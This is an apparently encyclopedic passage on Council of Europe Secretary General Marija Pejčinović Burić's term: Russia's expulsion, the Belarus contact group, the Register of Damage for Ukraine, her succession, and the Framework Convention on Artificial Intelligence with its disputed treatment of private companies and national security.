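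On 14 March, Pejčinović Burić told the Assembly that it was for the member states to decide "whether to leave the suspension in place or ask Russia to withdraw". In the same speech, *Extraordinary Session Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe*, she listed what she had done within her own powers. She had brought the Committee's measures into effect by writing to inform the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, of them. She had also extended the contracts of all local staff in Kyiv to the end of the year. Her staff had sent two minibuses from Strasbourg to Budapest to help bring colleagues from the Ukrainian border. Russia had missed its first budget payment of the year, so the secretariat was going to work out what would happen if the rest never came.

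Two lawyers from Agora, a Russian human rights group, gave a different account of the session. According to the English version of their notes, she "spoke in support of Russia's proposal to leave the organisation" (Chikov and Koroteev, 2022, in *Kirill Koroteev*). This cannot be right as it stands, because Russia announced its departure only the next day. The translator may have misread a phrase about a proposal *that* Russia leave, which was one of the options under Article 8, but her published speech does not favour either option. She did say that Russia's departure would be "a tragedy of sorts", because Russians would lose the protection of the European Court.

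Russia gave notice on 15 March in an attempt to leave before the Committee could expel it. Under Article 7 of the Statute, a member may withdraw by notifying the Secretary General, but a withdrawal announced in March takes effect only at the end of the year. Shortly after 10 p.m., Pejčinović Burić, the Committee and the Assembly jointly declared that they would proceed under Article 8 alone. The Committee brought its meeting forward by a day. Its members considered the Russian notice invalid because they had started the expulsion procedure on 25 February, according to Agence Europe's *Russian Federation officially excluded*. However, the notice meant that they no longer had to ask Russia to withdraw.

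Russia remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights until 16 September 2022, and people in Russia cannot take the state to the European Court over anything it has done since. The leaders of the Council of Europe expressed solidarity with the Russian people on the day of the expulsion, Euronews (2022) reported, but they could offer them no substitute for the Court. The risk that people in Turkey would also lose access to the Court may help explain why the Committee has not suspended Turkey over Kavala, who won all his victories there.

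The harshest criticism came from Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, who told the Assembly on 14 March that letting the Russian delegation vote again in 2019 had appeased an aggressor. The Assembly made that decision before Pejčinović Burić took office.

### The contact group on Belarus

Belarus has never been a member of the Council of Europe. In March 2022 the organisation broke off co-operation with the Belarusian government because of its complicity in the invasion of Ukraine, but it still had to decide how to deal with Belarusians who opposed that government, many of them in exile. Their best-known leader, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, addressed the Committee of Ministers in July. On 7 September the Committee invited Pejčinović Burić to set up a contact group with the democratic opposition and civil society, and to report back twice a year.

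She opened the Contact Group's first meeting with Tsikhanouskaya on 7 November. According to the Belarusian Helsinki Committee's *Contact Group of the Belarusian society in the Council of Europe* (2022), the Council of Europe's side included the Assembly and the office of the Commissioner for Human Rights, and the Belarusian side included various parts of civil society. The group offers expertise for a future democratic Belarus but cannot change how the present government behaves.

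Others had a large part in this relationship, which the tribute says she "pioneered". Coveney said that Ireland had made support for Belarusian democrats a priority while chairing the Committee, and according to the Council of Europe, Ireland had invited Tsikhanouskaya to speak there. The Committee then made the decision, and Pejčinović Burić built and ran the group. She and Tsikhanouskaya later called the group a model for other organisations in a joint article for Euronews, though both had an interest in its success.

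It has at least lasted into 2026. In February the organisation published a new list of the group's activities for 2026–2027, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe will continue in 2026-2027 its close collaboration*.

### The Reykjavik summit and the Register of Damage

The leaders of the member states met in Reykjavik on 16 and 17 May 2023, while Iceland chaired the Committee of Ministers. Pejčinović Burić had pushed for the summit, according to the tribute, but the leaders made the decisions there. They adopted principles on democracy and agreed to strengthen the organisation. They also discussed the environment and artificial intelligence, and the Council of Europe completed a treaty on artificial intelligence a year later.

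The leaders' most concrete decision was to create the Register of Damage for Ukraine, a record of claims for losses caused by Russia's aggression. People can submit claims for destroyed property, injuries and the death of relatives, and companies and the Ukrainian state can also make claims. The leaders set it up as an "enlarged partial agreement", a form of co-operation within the Council of Europe that states can choose to join, including non-members. By the end of the summit, 43 countries and the European Union had joined or said they intended to. The signatories pay the running costs.

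The Associated Press (2023) reported that the register, which does not itself pay compensation, was meant as the first part of a future compensation mechanism, and that Pejčinović Burić also promised support for efforts to set up a court to try the crime of aggression. She described the register as "a first, necessary, urgent step", according to Courthouse News. That is more accurate than the tribute's description of it as "the only legally binding international text on accountability for Russian aggression", because the agreement commits the states that joined it to running a register and places no obligations on Russia.

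On 16 May she announced that the Register of Damage for Ukraine would be operational in September, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states meeting in Reykjavik with Ukraine agree*, but it did not open for claims until April 2024. By September 2026 it had received 195,000 claims and recorded about 65,000 of them, and staff were still reviewing the rest, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine now fully open for compensation claims* (2026). All 43 categories of claim were open by then, and work was continuing on the next stage of the mechanism, an international claims commission.

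The tribute also lists the execution of the European Court's judgments among the summit's main subjects. Turkey was one of the 46 member states, and by then Kavala had been in prison for five and a half years.

### The succession

A Secretary General may serve two terms, as Jagland had done. In January 2024, eight months before her first term ended, Pejčinović Burić said she would not run again. In the passages Hina quoted from her letter to the agency, she called it an honour to have led the organisation "through these particularly challenging times" and said she was proud of its support for Ukraine, but did not explain why she was leaving.

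Three men applied to succeed her. Didier Reynders, whom she had beaten in 2019, was now the EU's justice commissioner. Indrek Saar was a former Estonian culture minister. Alain Berset had been Switzerland's home affairs minister from 2012 to 2023 and had twice held the country's one-year presidency.

Pejčinović Burić gave her last address to the Assembly on 24 June 2024, the day before it voted on her successor. She looked back on the pandemic and the other upheavals of her term, and warned of a "democratic retreat" in Europe and of "frightening anti-rights movements", according to Agence Europe's *Secretary General of Council of Europe takes stock of her term*. She said her successor would face new challenges.

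The election went to a second round, in which Berset won 114 votes, Saar 85 and Reynders 46, according to the Council of Europe's official result (2024). Berset won with about 47% of the 245 valid votes because the second round did not require a majority. Reynders had also lost in 2019, but this defeat was much heavier.

In her farewell to the ministers' deputies, Pejčinović Burić argued that the events of her term had proven the organisation's "absolute centrality" to a free and peaceful Europe. That is a large claim, given that the organisation was able to expel Russia but failed to secure one man's release from a Turkish prison. She had been more modest in March 2022, when she told the Assembly that the Council of Europe was not a security organisation and would not stop the war by itself. The Council of Europe reported that she called Berset "experienced, determined, and committed to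 the values of this Organisation". He succeeded her on 18 September 2024.

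## The artificial intelligence treaty and her public statements on AI, 2019–2026

On 5 September 2024, 13 days before Pejčinović Burić handed over to Berset, the Council of Europe opened its treaty on artificial intelligence for signature in Vilnius. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention) covers the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Preparatory work began shortly before her term, and negotiations ended six months before she left office. She promoted the treaty in speeches across Europe and at the United Nations, but governments decided what went into it.

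### Who wrote the treaty

At a meeting in Helsinki on 17 May 2019, the member states' foreign ministers agreed to explore a legal framework for AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence expert committee to explore the development of a legal framework* (2019). Pejčinović Burić was still Croatia's foreign minister. On 11 September, a week before she took office in Strasbourg, the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), as the Council of Europe (2019) announced. CAHAI had to find out whether such a framework was feasible and what it might contain. Its members represented all 47 member states and first met that November.

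CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a treaty. A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), then negotiated the text in ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Each member state had one vote. The CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, prepared the early drafts with help from the secretariat, and the committee published three versions in 2023.

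The European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, also negotiated. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The CAI completed the text in March 2024. The Parliamentary Assembly gave its opinion in April, the ministers' deputies approved the draft on 30 April, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

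Pejčinović Burić had no vote at any of these stages. She had some influence on the agenda, because she headed the secretariat that helped Schneider and the CAI had instructions to respond to the findings of her 2021 report on the state of democracy in Europe. In a statement the Council of Europe published the day after the CAI finished, she called the text "an extraordinary achievement" by the committee, and in June she publicly thanked Schneider as the conductor of the work.

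The Secretary General also has the clerical job of receiving the treaty's signatures, ratifications and declarations and informing the other states of them. Pejčinović Burić did this for less than two weeks.

### The risks she named

In her first statement on the subject, written while CAHAI was at work, Pejčinović Burić said that AI was already changing the information people receive and the choices they make, and that governments would use it more and more. She said it had "both benefits and risks" but did not list them.

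She was more specific in *Time to act* (2021), her June statement to a conference of ministers and the European Broadcasting Union. She said algorithms were writing news and moderating what people posted, often without readers noticing. People could reach more sources than ever but could not be sure which were authentic. In a pandemic, she added, good information could save lives. She wanted citizens to understand what AI meant for their privacy and freedom of expression.

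Discrimination was the danger she raised most often. In her lecture *Europe at a crossroads*, at the Riga Graduate School of Law on 17 March 2023, she asked how to stop algorithms from discriminating against individuals or groups. That May, in her *Lecture at the Comenius University of Bratislava*, she gave the example of algorithms that build profiles of people and use them to decide what each person sees. If an algorithm withholds a job advert from someone, she asked, "might that not be discrimination?" It is a good example because the person never hears of the job and so has no reason to complain.

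In Riga she also asked who would be legally responsible for attacks on election campaigns and voting systems. She returned to elections on 5 February 2024 in Kranj, Slovenia, in her speech *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She presented the Council of Europe's guidelines on technology in elections as one of its AI tools, and said they covered matters such as registering voters and processing results. The guidelines would help a government run an election securely, but would do little about a fake video of a candidate.

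According to the Council of Europe's *Secretary General at Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit in London*, Pejčinović Burić warned of deepfakes in political campaigns when she attended the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. She spoke about disinformation again in June 2024 at EuroDIG, an internet governance conference in Vilnius, in a year when more than four billion people could vote.

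She spoke most fully about AI in courts in her Kranj speech. She thought it could make the law more predictable and judgments more consistent, but that bias or mistakes would endanger the right to a fair trial. To address these risks, she pointed to an ethical charter from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. The charter's principles include keeping users informed and in control of their choices.

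She gave jobs much less attention. In Riga she asked what happens "when low-skilled jobs are replaced by machines", but did not answer the question. She was already familiar with the subject, having written a detailed report on youth unemployment in 2011. The treaty mentions employment only in its preamble, as one of the wider effects that states should consider.

None of these speeches mentions the risk that people could lose control of very advanced AI systems, or that someone could use AI to make weapons. The closest she came was at EuroDIG, where she said the treaty's safeguards would help keep AI from "going off the rails", by which she meant breaching the Council of Europe's standards. She probably left these risks out more because of her office than because of any view on how likely they were, since the organisation has no role in defence and the explanatory report limits the treaty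 to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not mention loss of control either, though its general duty to prevent risks to human rights could cover it.

She was also optimistic about the technology. In Kranj she cited better diagnosis of illness and less tedious or dangerous work as benefits. At EuroDIG she rejected the idea that regulation and innovation conflict, and said AI should actively promote equality as well as avoid bias.

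### Why she wanted it open to the world

Her main argument, which she made at Kranj, was that the challenges AI posed to human rights "do not stop at Europe's borders", so a treaty limited to Europe would not address much of the problem. Her slogan for the convention was "Made in Europe, but open to the world".

At EuroDIG, as Secretary General, she pointed to the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and data protection as precedents for the AI treaty. Countries outside Europe can also ratify both conventions. She called the cybercrime convention the "international gold standard" in its field and hoped the AI treaty would spread in the same way.

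At a UN event in September 2023, Pejčinović Burić invited more countries to join the negotiations. She named six non-member states that were already taking part. By February 2024, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined them, bringing the total to 11. Her invitation may have helped, but she said in the same speech that several countries had already applied, and the Committee of Ministers decided which to admit.

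The treaty is less open than she made it sound in March 2024, when she said that countries "from all over the world" could join once the ministers had adopted it. Only the member states, the EU and the 11 non-member states that negotiated it can sign now. Any other country has to wait until the treaty is in force, and then needs an invitation that every state already bound by it agrees to.

### What the convention requires

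A framework convention sets general principles and leaves the detail to national law and later agreements. The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires states to ensure that AI is used in ways consistent with human rights, and to try to stop it from being used to undermine elections, courts or other democratic institutions. States must also apply principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability from a system's design to its retirement.

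The treaty's later articles set out states' practical duties. Where an AI system could significantly affect someone's human rights, the state must ensure that the system is documented, that people have enough information to contest its decisions, and that they can complain to an authority. States should try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. States must also have measures to assess and reduce risks, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

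Each state must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance. Within two years of joining, the state must also report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have ratified the treaty. The Conference can make recommendations, and states settle disputes by negotiation.

Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure" give governments a lot of discretion over many of these duties, and a state that already has suitable laws can keep them. According to the explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

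The system that withheld a job advert in her Bratislava example would probably belong to a private company. Article 3, the most disputed part of the text, determines whether the convention's duties apply to that company.

### The dispute over companies and national security

| Activity | What Article 3 provides |
|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | The convention applies |
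| AI used by other companies | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
| AI used to protect national security | The state may leave it out, but must still respect international law and its democratic institutions |
| Research on systems not yet available for use | Outside the convention, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National defence | Outside the convention |

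A state can apply the convention's principles and duties to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) says that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel had reportedly wanted to exclude private companies altogether. The Council of Europe defended letting states choose as necessary because legal systems differ around the world. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes the treatment of companies to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

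Civil society groups objected before the text was final. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (5 March 2024) called on the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally. It argued that private companies supply most of the AI systems that affect people, so a treaty that let states exempt them would protect very little. More than 90 organisations supported the letter, including Access Now and Reporters Without Borders.

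The Parliamentary Assembly agreed with much of this. In April it welcomed the treaty but unanimously called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole", PACE reported. It urged member states to apply the convention to companies in full, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would persuade the others to do the same. After the treaty was adopted, the Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) warned that the phrase "appropriate measures" was vague enough to allow weak measures.

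The explanatory report supports that worry. It says states must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it allows voluntary measures and requires no new legislation, so a government could rely largely on companies' own promises. Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, complained that nobody had explained what the other measures could be. The report does give examples, but they are not very demanding.

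The open letter asked negotiators to reject any blanket exemption for national security. AlgorithmWatch feared that governments would use such an exemption for face recognition in public places, AI at borders or the scanning of social media profiles. The final wording offers some protection, because human rights law still applies to exempt systems and, under the explanatory report, ordinary police work remains within the convention as long as national security is not at stake. But governments will usually be the first to decide whether it is, and the convention's duties on documentation, complaints and risk assessment do not apply to the systems they exempt.

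Babická and Giacomin's criticism of the research exemption is weaker. They argued that the exemption prevents early checks and could produce systems that violate human rights by design, but they did not discuss the exception for risky testing. According to the explanatory report, systems that come out of research are also expected to comply once they are available, including in how their makers designed them.

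In March 2024, Pejčinović Burić said the finished treaty text "strikes the right regulatory balance" "precisely because" governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed. Her reason is the weak part of the claim. EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (July 2023) reported that the negotiating states had excluded civil society observers from the group that drafted the treaty. The observers could comment, but they did not get the equal treatment of companies that they asked for. Many of them had publicly opposed the compromise days before she praised it.

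Her own case for a global treaty contained a better argument for the compromise. Strict rules for companies might have kept out the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel, all of which have signed. Their participation would justify the concession if they ratified the treaty, but none had by October 2026.

### Where the treaty stands

Eunews (2024) reported that the treaty gained ten signatories in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, including the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. Albania became the 21st on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe. Five of the 11 non-member states that negotiated the treaty have signed it (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). The other six, including Australia and Mexico, have not.

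The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at the Committee of Ministers' session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

Three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies, according to the register in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the convention's principles and duties to companies. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, which it passed before signing the convention. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying any, although the declarations are supposed to give other states legal certainty.

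The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the register still showed only one on 23 October 2026. An EU ratification does not count towards those three, and no EU country, including Croatia, has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from member states outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not apply until 1 April 2027.
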